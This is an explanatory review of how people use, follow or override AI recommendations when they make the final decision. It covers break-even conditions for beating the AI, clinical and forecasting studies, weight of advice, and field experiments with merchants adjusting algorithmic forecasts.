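# Follow or adjust: how people use AI recommendations when they make the final decision

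## What a follow-or-adjust design is and when it can beat both human and AI

In a follow-or-adjust design, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, free to accept, change or reject the recommendation. Examples include a judge who sees a risk score before ruling on bail, a radiologist who reads a scan alongside a program's estimate of disease, and a planner who can overwrite the sales forecast from the company's software. Courts, hospitals, firms and AI laboratories mostly adopt this design hoping that the person and the AI will catch each other's mistakes and so decide better together than either would alone.

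Whether a follow-or-adjust design beats both the human and the AI depends on a condition that gets harder to meet as the AI gets better.

### Three other ways to use the same AI

The simplest alternative is full automation, where the AI's answer is the decision and nobody reviews it. Another is delegation, where either the person or the AI handles each case alone. For example, a program might clear the easy scans and pass the rest to a doctor, who reads them unaided. In Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, people shared a classification task with an AI that was better at it than they were. Together they could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI chose which cases to hand over, not when the people did.

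The other option is a formula that computes an answer from both judgments, which nobody can override. If the judgments are numbers, the formula might be an average weighted by how accurate each source has been. For yes-no questions, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a sceptical rule and an alert rule. The sceptical rule diagnoses a disease only if both the doctor and the AI see it. This reduces false alarms and tends to suit rare diseases. The alert rule diagnoses the disease if either of them sees it, so it misses fewer patients, and it tends to suit common diseases.

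In a follow-or-adjust design, the person combines their own judgment with the AI's recommendation, and can do so differently in every case. People can use this discretion badly, but it is also why the design might beat both the human and the AI. Campagner and colleagues build on an earlier impossibility result by Peng and co-authors that a rule based only on each party's overall accuracy generally cannot beat both of them. Beating both therefore generally requires some way to distinguish one case from the next.

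### What the designer decides

What it means to follow an AI's advice depends on the form the advice takes. With a label ("fracture" or "no fracture"), the person can either follow it or override it. With a probability, the person has to decide how likely a disease must be before treatment makes sense. With a number, such as next month's expected sales, the person can move part of the way toward it. Researchers measure this movement as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advised number, as a share of the distance between them. Someone who first guessed 100, saw 140 and settled on 110 gave the advice a weight of 0.25. With a plan or a draft, such as a treatment schedule or a letter, the person can keep most of it and rewrite one part, which makes it hard to say whether they overrode the AI.

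Designs also differ in when people see the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish sequential advice, which arrives after the person has committed to a judgment, from concurrent advice, which is there from the start. The sequential order lets researchers see exactly what the advice changed, but people may cling to their first guess, and many workplaces never collect an unaided judgment.

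The designer also chooses which changes to allow. A system might permit any answer, only corrections within a set range around the AI's number, or only a choice between the AI's answer and the person's own. Overriding can take one click, or require a written reason and a supervisor's signature. Advice can accompany every case or only some. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) adds the role that the AI plays (a peer, a coach, or a provocateur that challenges the person's assumptions) and whether it gives advice unprompted or only when asked. These choices, many of which look like interface details, can matter a great deal because they change how often people override and, more importantly, which recommendations they override.

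### Two standards of success and four outcomes

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together perform better than either does alone. Some researchers call it synergy. Augmentation is a weaker standard, which requires only that the human perform better with the AI than without it, regardless of how well the AI performs alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, define complementarity in terms of expected loss, a measure of average error. The pair's loss must be strictly lower than both the human's and the algorithm's.

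The standard is all-or-nothing. A human-AI pair that scores 80.1% when the AI alone scores 80% has achieved complementarity, even if the extra tenth of a point took a hundred hours of a specialist's time. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses the objection that complementarity is an after-the-fact score that ignores the size of the gain and the resources used to achieve it. The objection is fair, so the arithmetic below gives the margin as well as whether the pair achieved complementarity.

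For a single recommendation there are four possibilities.

| | The person follows | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Right decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| The AI is wrong | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Right decision, if the person finds the right answer |

How often people follow an AI's recommendations is a poor measure of how well they decide. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten yes-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven. A person follows seven recommendations and overrides three, so the follow rate is 70% whichever three they override. If all three overrides correct AI errors, all ten decisions are right. If only two do, eight are right; if one does, six; and if none do, four.

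### The break-even condition

Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the rate at which the person overrides right advice, and w the rate at which the person overrides wrong advice. A person who rejects a wrong answer may not find the right one, so let h be the share of overrides of wrong advice that end on the right answer.

The AI is right in a share p of cases, and the person leaves 1 − r of those alone, which yields p(1 − r) right decisions. The AI is wrong in the other 1 − p. There the person overrides a share w and succeeds in a share h of the attempts, which adds (1 − p)wh. So:

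joint accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)wh

Subtract p, the accuracy of the AI working alone, and what remains is (1 − p)wh − pr. That is errors repaired minus right answers spoiled. The pair beats the AI only if this is positive, which rearranges to:

wh / r > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. The left-hand side is the override ratio, w/r, discounted for overrides that replace one wrong answer with another. A yes-no decision has no discount (h = 1), because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

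Suppose an AI scores 0.80 on a yes-no task and a person working alone scores 0.70. With advice, the person overrides 10% of the AI's right recommendations, so in 100 cases the pair loses 8 of the AI's 80 right answers and keeps 72. If the person also overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations, that corrects 6 of the 20 errors, and the pair scores 0.78, eight points better than the person alone and two points worse than the AI. If the person instead overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations, that corrects 12 errors, and the pair scores 0.84, better than both. The override ratio, which is the percentage of wrong recommendations overridden divided by the percentage of right ones overridden, is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. At p = 0.80, the pair beats the AI when this ratio is above 4.

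In a yes-no task, the condition means that more than half of all overrides must be of wrong advice. Wrong advice accounts for 6 of the 14 overrides in the losing version and 12 of the 20 in the winning version.

Augmentation is much easier to achieve, because the pair only has to beat the unaided human. If this person had caught none of the AI's errors, the pair would still have scored 0.72 and done so, since following a better adviser most of the time raises the score. A hospital that compares doctors who use an AI tool with doctors who don't can therefore report a real improvement without noticing that the tool alone would have done better.

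The threshold climbs steeply as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy (p) | Override ratio needed | Most right advice a person can override, even when catching every error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

If the successful person from the example (r = 0.10, w = 0.60) works with an AI whose accuracy is 0.95, the pair's accuracy is 0.885. That is more than six points below the AI alone, although the same habits improved on the weaker AI by four points. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit on the total number of overrides. In yes-no tasks, a person who follows less than a fraction 2p − 1 of the recommendations, where p is the AI's accuracy, cannot beat the AI, however well they choose their overrides. This minimum is 40% when the AI's accuracy is 0.70 and 80% when it is 0.90.

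r and w will change as the AI changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on high-performing automation. If so, w falls as the required ratio rises. The errors that a very good AI still makes may also be on cases that people find hard.

The formula also shows how making overrides harder affects the pair's performance. Suppose that requiring a written justification halves both r and w. Their ratio stays the same, so a pair that did better or worse than the AI still does, but by half as much. The two-point loss in the example shrinks to one point, and the four-point gain shrinks to two. The requirement prevents some mistaken overrides, but also some justified ones. It can raise a pair from below the AI's performance to above it only if it discourages mistaken overrides more than justified ones.

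### The condition in seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues derive the same requirement differently. They classify each decision by whether the clinician's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. They prove that if the final decision always matches what the clinician and AI agree on, the pair beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone if and only if two conditions hold. The first, Human Correction, is that the AI is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the clinician against the AI. This is the more-than-half rule from above. The second, Algorithmic Correction, is that the clinician is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the AI against the clinician.

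They then checked seven datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw AI advice and decided again. The counts of each outcome in these datasets directly give the rates in the break-even formula.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Right advice spoiled (r) | Wrong advice repaired (wh) | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 20% | 66% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
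| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 17% | 29% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 16% | 49% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 10% | 39% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 10% | 63% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 5% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11% | 86% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

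Clinicians did better with AI assistance than without it in all seven studies. In three of them, clinicians working with the AI also beat the AI alone. The ulcerative colitis study is very close to the worked example. The AI alone scored 0.80. Clinicians gave a wrong answer in a tenth of the cases where its advice was right and corrected about six tenths of its errors, which produced a joint score of 0.84.

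The knee and colorectal rows show the importance of keeping the AI's correct recommendations. The radiologists in the knee study corrected two thirds of the AI's errors but still did worse than the AI because they also rejected a fifth of its correct recommendations. The endoscopists who looked at colorectal lesions rarely changed a correct recommendation, so they did better than the AI even though they corrected well under half of its errors.

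In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all three successes the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Seven studies of different tasks can't establish that effect. A simpler possible explanation is that clinicians who are less accurate than the AI are less able to correct it, whether or not they are also less willing. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI, so the researchers partly created the mistakes that the clinicians had to catch.

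### Where good overrides come from

This arithmetic doesn't explain how a person could know which recommendations to reject. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2024 paper, suggests that the person may have different information from the AI, or a different ability to make sense of the same information.

Private information means relevant facts that the human has and the AI does not. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula that is usually accurate predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Researchers still call these "broken-leg cases". They are rare by nature, and people can persuade themselves they have spotted one when they haven't.

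Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, split the benefit of assistance into two parts. One is the value of what the AI adds beyond what the human already knows. The other is a penalty for using the advice badly, for instance by counting evidence twice when it lies behind both opinions (correlation neglect). Advice does harm when the penalty is the larger part. In their model the outcome depends on how much of the AI's information duplicates the human's:

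- With little overlap, even a person who uses the advice imperfectly gains from it, and the pair beats both parties until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, and it's best to withhold the advice until the AI has improved.
- With heavy overlap, the best arrangement jumps straight from the human alone to the AI alone, and assisting the human is never the best choice.

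In every version, the AI alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving but people don't get better at using it. The steep thresholds in the break-even table also support this conclusion.

Different information helps only if it leads to different mistakes, because a person who tends to err on the same cases as the AI can correct few of its errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must relate for the two to complement each other, and tests them on forecasting questions about real events. Current models mostly failed to meet these conditions, and prompts asking a model to err differently from people had limited effect.

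Donahue and colleagues use invented numbers to show that the pattern of errors can determine whether a human and an algorithm together do better than either alone. There are two equally common types of patient, and the average loss is 0.75 for the human and 0.50 for the algorithm. In the first scenario, the human's loss is 1.00 on the first type and 0.50 on the second, while the algorithm's is 0.35 and 0.65. A decision-maker who puts three quarters of the weight on whichever party is better for each type has an average loss of 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. In the second scenario, the two parties' strengths differ more, with losses of 1.15 and 0.35 for the human and 0.20 and 0.80 for the algorithm. The averages and the decision-maker's weighting are the same as before, but the joint loss falls to 0.45, which is better than either alone.

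The successful pair does worse than the human alone on the second type of patient, with a loss of 0.46 instead of 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever the pair beats both the human and the algorithm on average, at least one group does worse than it did under the human alone. If the groups differ by race or sex, the gain in average accuracy comes with a fairness problem.

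### Advise, automate or leave alone

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, ask when an organisation should replace people with an AI and when it should give them its advice. Their condition starts from the person's unaided accuracy, here q, and from two habits. Let a be the share of cases in which a person who would have been wrong switches to right advice, and b the share in which a person who would have been right gives way to wrong advice. The proof appears in the paper's online appendix, under the title *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*. The AI alone beats the assisted person if:

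[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)] > (1 − b) / (1 − a)

This is equivalent to the break-even condition. In their model, a person who gets right advice decides wrongly only if their own answer is wrong and they stick to it, so r = (1 − q)(1 − a). A person who gets wrong advice decides correctly only if their own answer is right and they stick to it, so wh = q(1 − b). Substituting both expressions makes the two inequalities the same.

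Their version shows the person's behavior more clearly. In the example with p = 0.80 and q = 0.70, the AI's odds of being right are about 1.7 times the person's. The losing pair describes someone who gives up a right answer for a wrong recommendation 57% of the time, and the winning pair describes someone who does so 14% of the time. Both accept two thirds of the good advice they need. The condition for beating the human alone is easier to meet, because the same 1.7 only has to exceed b/a, and it does so by a wide margin even for the person who gives up a right answer 57% of the time.

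Fügener and colleagues distinguish two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity exists when humans and AI are good at different cases, and it favours automation, with people kept for the cases that suit them. Within-task complementarity exists when the person is good at telling right advice from wrong within a case, and it favours having the AI advise the person.

They tested the idea on data from an experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten categories. Of these workers, 146 worked alone and 160 had recommendations from an AI that got 77 images right. Compared with one unaided person per image, giving every image to the AI raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. Giving every person advice raised it by 11.7, so the assisted people beat the AI. Using a mixture of the AI alone, advised people and unaided people raised it by 19.5. With as many human judgments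 as images, the best allocation gave the AI the 64 easiest images, assigned one advised person to each of the next 16, and assigned several unaided people to each of the 20 hardest. A follow-or-adjust design can therefore pass the complementarity test and still be much less accurate than the best allocation of the same people and AI.

Workers in a third group also saw how certain the AI was. They gave less weight to wrong advice but also slightly less weight to correct advice, and their accuracy barely changed.

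### The trouble with "appropriate reliance"

The goal in much research on these designs is appropriate reliance, usually defined as following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition has no proper statistical basis and leads to contradictions.

The losing pair from the worked example illustrates this, because the person appears to trust the AI both too little and too much on the same cases. The pair scored 0.78 and the AI alone scored 0.80, so the person would have done better to follow the AI every time, which looks like under-reliance. But of the 22 wrong decisions, 14 came from following wrong advice and only 8 from overriding right advice, which looks like over-reliance.

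The definition also makes the quality of a decision depend on an outcome the person could not have known. Someone who follows a recommendation that is 90% likely to be right has decided well, even if it turns out to be wrong. The definition also does not distinguish misjudging how likely the AI is to be right from choosing badly given that judgment.

Guo and colleagues start instead from an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the real one, weighs it perfectly, and in each case picks either the human's recommendation or the AI's. The ideal decision-maker's score is the benchmark, and the baseline is the score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. The difference between benchmark and baseline is the most that combining the human and the AI could gain. Reliance is the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI, and the appropriate rate is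 the ideal decision-maker's.

Suppose a human and an AI make the same 100 yes-no decisions. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right on 20 and the human on 10, so the AI scores 80 and the human 70. Ten of the disagreements look unusual, and the human is right on eight of them. The other 20 look routine, and the human is right on two. The ideal decision-maker sides with the human on the unusual cases and with the AI on the routine ones, and scores 86. This means following the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the appropriate rate of reliance is two thirds.

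Suppose Anna also sides with the AI in two thirds of disagreements, but picks them at random, and scores about 77. Ben always sides with the AI and scores 80. Anna relies on the AI at the ideal rate, so everything she loses is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from not being able to tell when to follow the AI and when not to. Ben's shortfall of six points is all reliance loss, since nobody who always follows the AI could do better than 80. Anna needs help recognising the unusual cases, and telling her to change how much she trusts the AI wouldn't provide it.

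Guo and colleagues applied this method to three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that the original interpretations had not accounted for. The method requires a record of what people would have decided unaided, which concurrent designs don't produce. It also lets the ideal decision-maker choose only between two recommendations, so it can't allow for a compromise or a third answer that beats both.

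### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

Institutions often keep a person in charge of the final decision even when they have no evidence that this improves accuracy. A patient or a defendant can demand reasons from a doctor or a judge, and a professional who signs a decision can be liable for it. Turchi and colleagues point out that some settings require a clear chain of accountability, though they add that joint decisions make it harder to trace who contributed what. EU law also encourages human control. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such output too readily. The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment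 that took effect in July 2026, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it sets no standard for how often overrides should be right. A hospital could give its doctors every power the article lists, and their decisions with the AI could still be worse than the AI's alone. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act makes the companies that provide AI systems responsible for enabling awareness of the bias but does not adequately address two of its causes, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it.

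## Forecasters who adjust an algorithm's number

A sales planner whose software forecasts 260 units can adjust that number, to 240 or 300 for example, instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Estimates therefore need their own version of the break-even condition for yes-no decisions, based on how far the person moves toward the AI's number and in which cases.

Psychologists study this with judge-advisor experiments, in which the "judge" is the person making the estimate. The judge writes down a first number, sees the advice, and then gives a final number. Some experiments pay a bonus for accuracy. Researchers use the two numbers and the advice to calculate the weight of advice, which is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it outright.

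### How much weight the advice deserves

Call the human's first estimate H, the AI's estimate A and the weight w. The final estimate is then (1 − w)H + wA. Suppose that neither party is too high or too low on average, that their errors have standard deviations s_h and s_a, and that those errors have correlation c. The variance of the final error is:

(1 − w)²s_h² + w²s_a² + 2w(1 − w)c·s_h·s_a

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

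best w = (s_h² − c·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2c·s_h·s_a)

Suppose a planner's typical error (the standard deviation) is 10 units and an AI's is 8. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 100/164, or 0.61. The table shows how this weight changes as the errors become more closely related, and the effect of using other weights.

| Correlation of errors (c) | Best weight on the AI | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.61 | Typical error at a weight of 0.30 |
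|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 |

If the planner's errors are unrelated to the AI's, averaging their two forecasts brings the error far below the AI's 8 units. Averaging cancels part of both errors, so the planner doesn't need to know which of the AI's numbers are wrong. This doesn't work for a yes-no decision, because there is no halfway point between the two answers.

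When the planner's errors and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.8, the planner's estimate adds nothing. The planner's error is then the AI's error plus some unrelated noise, so mixing in the planner's number only adds the noise. Above 0.8, the best weight on the AI's number exceeds 1, which means the planner should go past that number, away from their own first guess. Few people seem likely to do this. Correlations this high are plausible when the planner and the software both work from the same sales history. At 0.8, a planner who treats the two forecasts as independent will still give the AI's number a weight of 0.61 and end up with an error of 8.3, which is worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues include this mistake, called correlation neglect, in their model.

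The formula also shows how far people can miss the best weight and still beat the AI. The variance is a parabola in w, so weights equally far above and below the best one give the same variance. A weight of 1 reproduces the AI alone, so the pair beats the AI when the weight lies between 1 and the point equally far on the other side of the best weight. With uncorrelated errors, that range runs from 0.22 to 1. At a correlation of 0.5 it starts at 0.43, and at 0.8 no weight beats the AI.

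### How much weight people give it

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) summarise decades of research on advice from humans. Someone advised by one randomly chosen person should generally give that advice and their own estimate equal weight (0.50 each), but people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards the advice. In the example above, a planner who moves that far towards the AI's forecast is more accurate than the AI if their errors are unrelated, and less accurate if the correlation is 0.5.

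Distrust of the adviser does not fully explain why people adjust its number. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), 292 adults drew balls from an urn and could also learn from a partner's draws. They gave the partner's information 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the draws, and so had no reason to doubt them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. People respond too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrate the precision of their own information than because they underrate the AI. If that is right, publishing the AI's accuracy figures addresses the smaller cause.

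### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it forecast, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Since the algorithm was the better forecaster, relying on it less made their forecasts less accurate.

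Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. Everyone saw the same number, 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants. Half learned that it came from other people, and the rest learned that an algorithm had computed it from other people's estimates. Both descriptions were true. The average weight of advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithm label. Similar experiments on song rankings and romantic attraction had the same result. Researchers asked to predict the outcome expected the reverse.

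Even the group that relied more on the advice relied on it too little. The true weight was 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, and by moving only 45% of the way toward it, the group missed more than half of the possible improvement.

The two papers make different comparisons. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with another person's, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm make errors. Logg and colleagues point out that control groups in those 2015 experiments, who had not seen the algorithm perform, chose it more often than they chose themselves or another person. So someone can trust an algorithm more than a stranger, trust their own first estimate more than either, and stop using the algorithm after seeing it make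 errors.

Company forecasters are likely to rely too little on an algorithm for all of these reasons. They compare the software with their own judgment, see its errors every month, and have experience. Surprisingly, in the last of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

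*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which people chose between using their own forecasts and using an imperfect algorithm's, with pay that depended on accuracy. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the changes they could make were severely restricted.

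The improvement came from people using the algorithm when they would otherwise have relied on themselves. This is augmentation, and it doesn't show that their changes improved the algorithm's forecasts. If people can move a forecast by at most five units, they can't make it more than five units worse, but a planner who knows about an extra order for 60 units can add only five of them.

### Partial following in a pension choice

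*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from a task with no single right answer. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choices. Their bonus depended on how their portfolio performed. Half were randomly assigned to see an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a more conservative one from GPT-4o. Both were leading models at the time, but participants knew only that an AI had produced the recommendation.

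Choi and colleagues placed every final portfolio on a scale from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). The two groups' average positions were 0.37 apart, compared with the full point expected if everyone had adopted the advice. This gap measures the same kind of influence as weight of advice, but it compares groups rather than each person's two answers. Its advantage is that random assignment isolates the effect of the advice.

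Participants' behaviour varied quite a lot around the average. About 19% changed nothing. Of those who revised, 95% moved in the direction of the advice, and they made about half of the suggested change. Many also made changes that the AI hadn't suggested. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect on how much of the advice participants adopted.

People whose first portfolio was less efficient than the recommendation revised more, but much of that revision was not toward the recommendation, and they did not end up noticeably closer to it than others did. Those who wrongly believed their first portfolio was better than the recommendation revised as much as others, but less in the AI's direction. Both patterns are correlations, and participants stated their beliefs after deciding. The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably changing their Sharpe ratio, a standard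 measure of return per unit of risk. So the choice of model shifted people's exposure to the market even though most of them followed the advice only in part.

### Why a constant weight fails

The best-weight formula assumes that the two parties' errors have the same pattern in every case. Private information breaks this assumption, because a planner may have decisive information about only a few products.

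Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units each for a cereal and a coffee. Nothing unusual is happening to the cereal, and it will sell 100. The coffee will be on promotion, which isn't in the software's data, and it will sell 160. The planner forecasts 120 for the cereal, which is a poor guess. For the coffee, the planner expects 90 units of ordinary sales plus 60 from the promotion, for a total of 150.

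| What the planner does | Cereal forecast | Error | Coffee forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only their own forecast | 120 | 20 | 150 | 10 |
| Goes halfway to the software's number | 110 | 10 | 125 | 35 |
| Uses only the software's number | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Adds only the promotion to the software's number | 100 | 0 | 160 | 0 |

Giving the software more weight improves the cereal forecast but worsens the coffee forecast, and giving it less does the reverse, so no constant weight gets both right. Even choosing between the software's forecast and the forecaster's separately for each product leaves an error of 10 on the coffee.

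It's easy to see why with a little algebra. Let g be the true effect of what only the planner knows, and let n be the gap between the planner's guess about ordinary sales and the software's. The planner's forecast is A + n + g. Averaging it with the software's forecast at weight w gives:

A + (1 − w)n + (1 − w)g

Averaging the two forecasts shrinks g and the planner's mistake by the same factor. For the coffee, going halfway loses 30 of the 60 promotion units and keeps half of the planner's 10-unit mistake about ordinary sales. For the cereal, where g is zero, it adds half of a 20-unit mistake and no useful information. The planner wants A + g, and no average of the two forecasts will reliably produce it.

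In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) hypothesize that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using a constant weight whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this naive advice weighting. It would lead people to follow the algorithm too closely when they know something useful and not closely enough when they don't. Because both errors would come from the constant weight, urging people to trust the algorithm more or less would reduce one error but increase the other.

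Choi and colleagues tested this in an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. Participants did lean toward a constant weight, and this raised their prediction error by 20–61%. The researchers describe the weight as responding only weakly to which of the two forecasts was more informative.

A second experiment tested feature transparency, which is telling people what inputs an algorithm uses without necessarily explaining how it works. This cut prediction error by 25%, probably because planners can't tell which facts only they have unless they know what the software already uses. A planner who adds 20 units for Christmas to a forecast that already includes the season counts Christmas twice. With a list of inputs, the planner can avoid that mistake and easily see that the promotion is missing.

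In the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues steered participants away from averaging and toward using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm (the last row of the coffee table). Prediction error fell by 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, supports the same idea in a setting where the algorithm makes the final prediction and human judgment is one of its inputs. Companies usually ask people for a full forecast. Ibrahim and co-authors propose asking how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it doesn't use. They prove that, because people's judgments contain random error, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast. In the coffee example, a planner who answers "add 60" gives only an estimate of the promotion's effect, while an answer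 of "150" also includes a bad guess about ordinary sales that the algorithm can't cleanly separate out.

Both approaches still require the planner to estimate g, which is hard. In two experiments on sales promotions, forecasters had a baseline forecast, along with the average sales increase from past promotions and other details that might be relevant to the new one. They misinterpreted these details, which also distracted them from the average. A real planner may know that there is a promotion and still badly misjudge its effect.

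### What planners in companies do

Most organisations adjust their statistical sales forecasts by hand, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024). The usual justification is that forecasters have information that the statistical model lacks. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov give the examples of business interruptions and competitors' actions, which might suddenly change demand and which an extrapolation from past sales would miss.

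Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and co-authors collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies for *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). In three of the four companies, forecasters' adjustments to the algorithm's number improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests a general bias toward optimism.

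An adjustment brings a forecast closer to actual sales only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the forecast's error. If the software forecasts 100 and sales turn out to be 130, adding 40 helps and adding 80 hurts. Large adjustments have more room to overshoot, but they still tend to do better than small ones, probably because planners make them for a reason, such as a promotion or the loss of a customer. Planners need much less reason to nudge a forecast from 100 to 103, and a nudge like that may reflect only a hunch.

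The planners in these companies chose when to adjust and by how much, so a large adjustment was probably a sign that they had information. Telling planners without information to make bigger adjustments would only add noise. A better rule would discourage small changes. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four company case studies, recommends limiting judgmental adjustments and concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles of this kind. Limiting the number of adjustments differs from limiting their size, as Dietvorst and colleagues did in their experiments, because a cap on size would block large, well-founded changes and still allow small ones.

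### Two field experiments with merchants

Records like these can show whether adjusted forecasts were more accurate, but not whether the company earned more. Two field experiments at spare-parts retailers measured profits directly, with opposite results.

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), an automobile parts retailer let merchants override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. This fits the private-information account, since a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from.

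Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, compared full automation with a system in which merchants could change the sales forecast used by an inventory algorithm. Letting merchants change the forecast raised profits by 4.92% on average.

The two experiments let merchants change different things. In the later one, they corrected a forecast, and an algorithm still used it to make the stocking decision. This is similar to asking people only for what they know, which may explain the better result. But neither experiment compared the two approaches within one company, and differences in the tools and products could also explain it.

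The web appendix to the later paper details where the gain came from. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, or more than 700 products per merchant. Kesavan and colleagues expected adjustments to help most where merchants had the motivation, opportunity and ability to improve on the algorithm. They took high-margin products as a sign of motivation, growing products as a sign of opportunity and large suppliers as a sign of ability.

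Merchants' adjustments improved accuracy most for growing products, where they cut the mean squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error was about 2.25 with or without adjustments. Only 521 of the products were growing, so merchants spent most of their effort where adjustments did little to improve the forecast. Adjustments also reduced the error for high-margin products, from 2.55 to 1.81. For low-margin products, the error rose from 2.18 to 2.69, though that increase could be due to chance.

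Among established products, merchants changed 82% of high-margin forecasts, by an average of 17%, and 79% of low-margin forecasts, by an average of 13%. Only the high-margin changes detectably increased profit, so a manager could learn almost nothing about whether merchants should intervene from how often they did.

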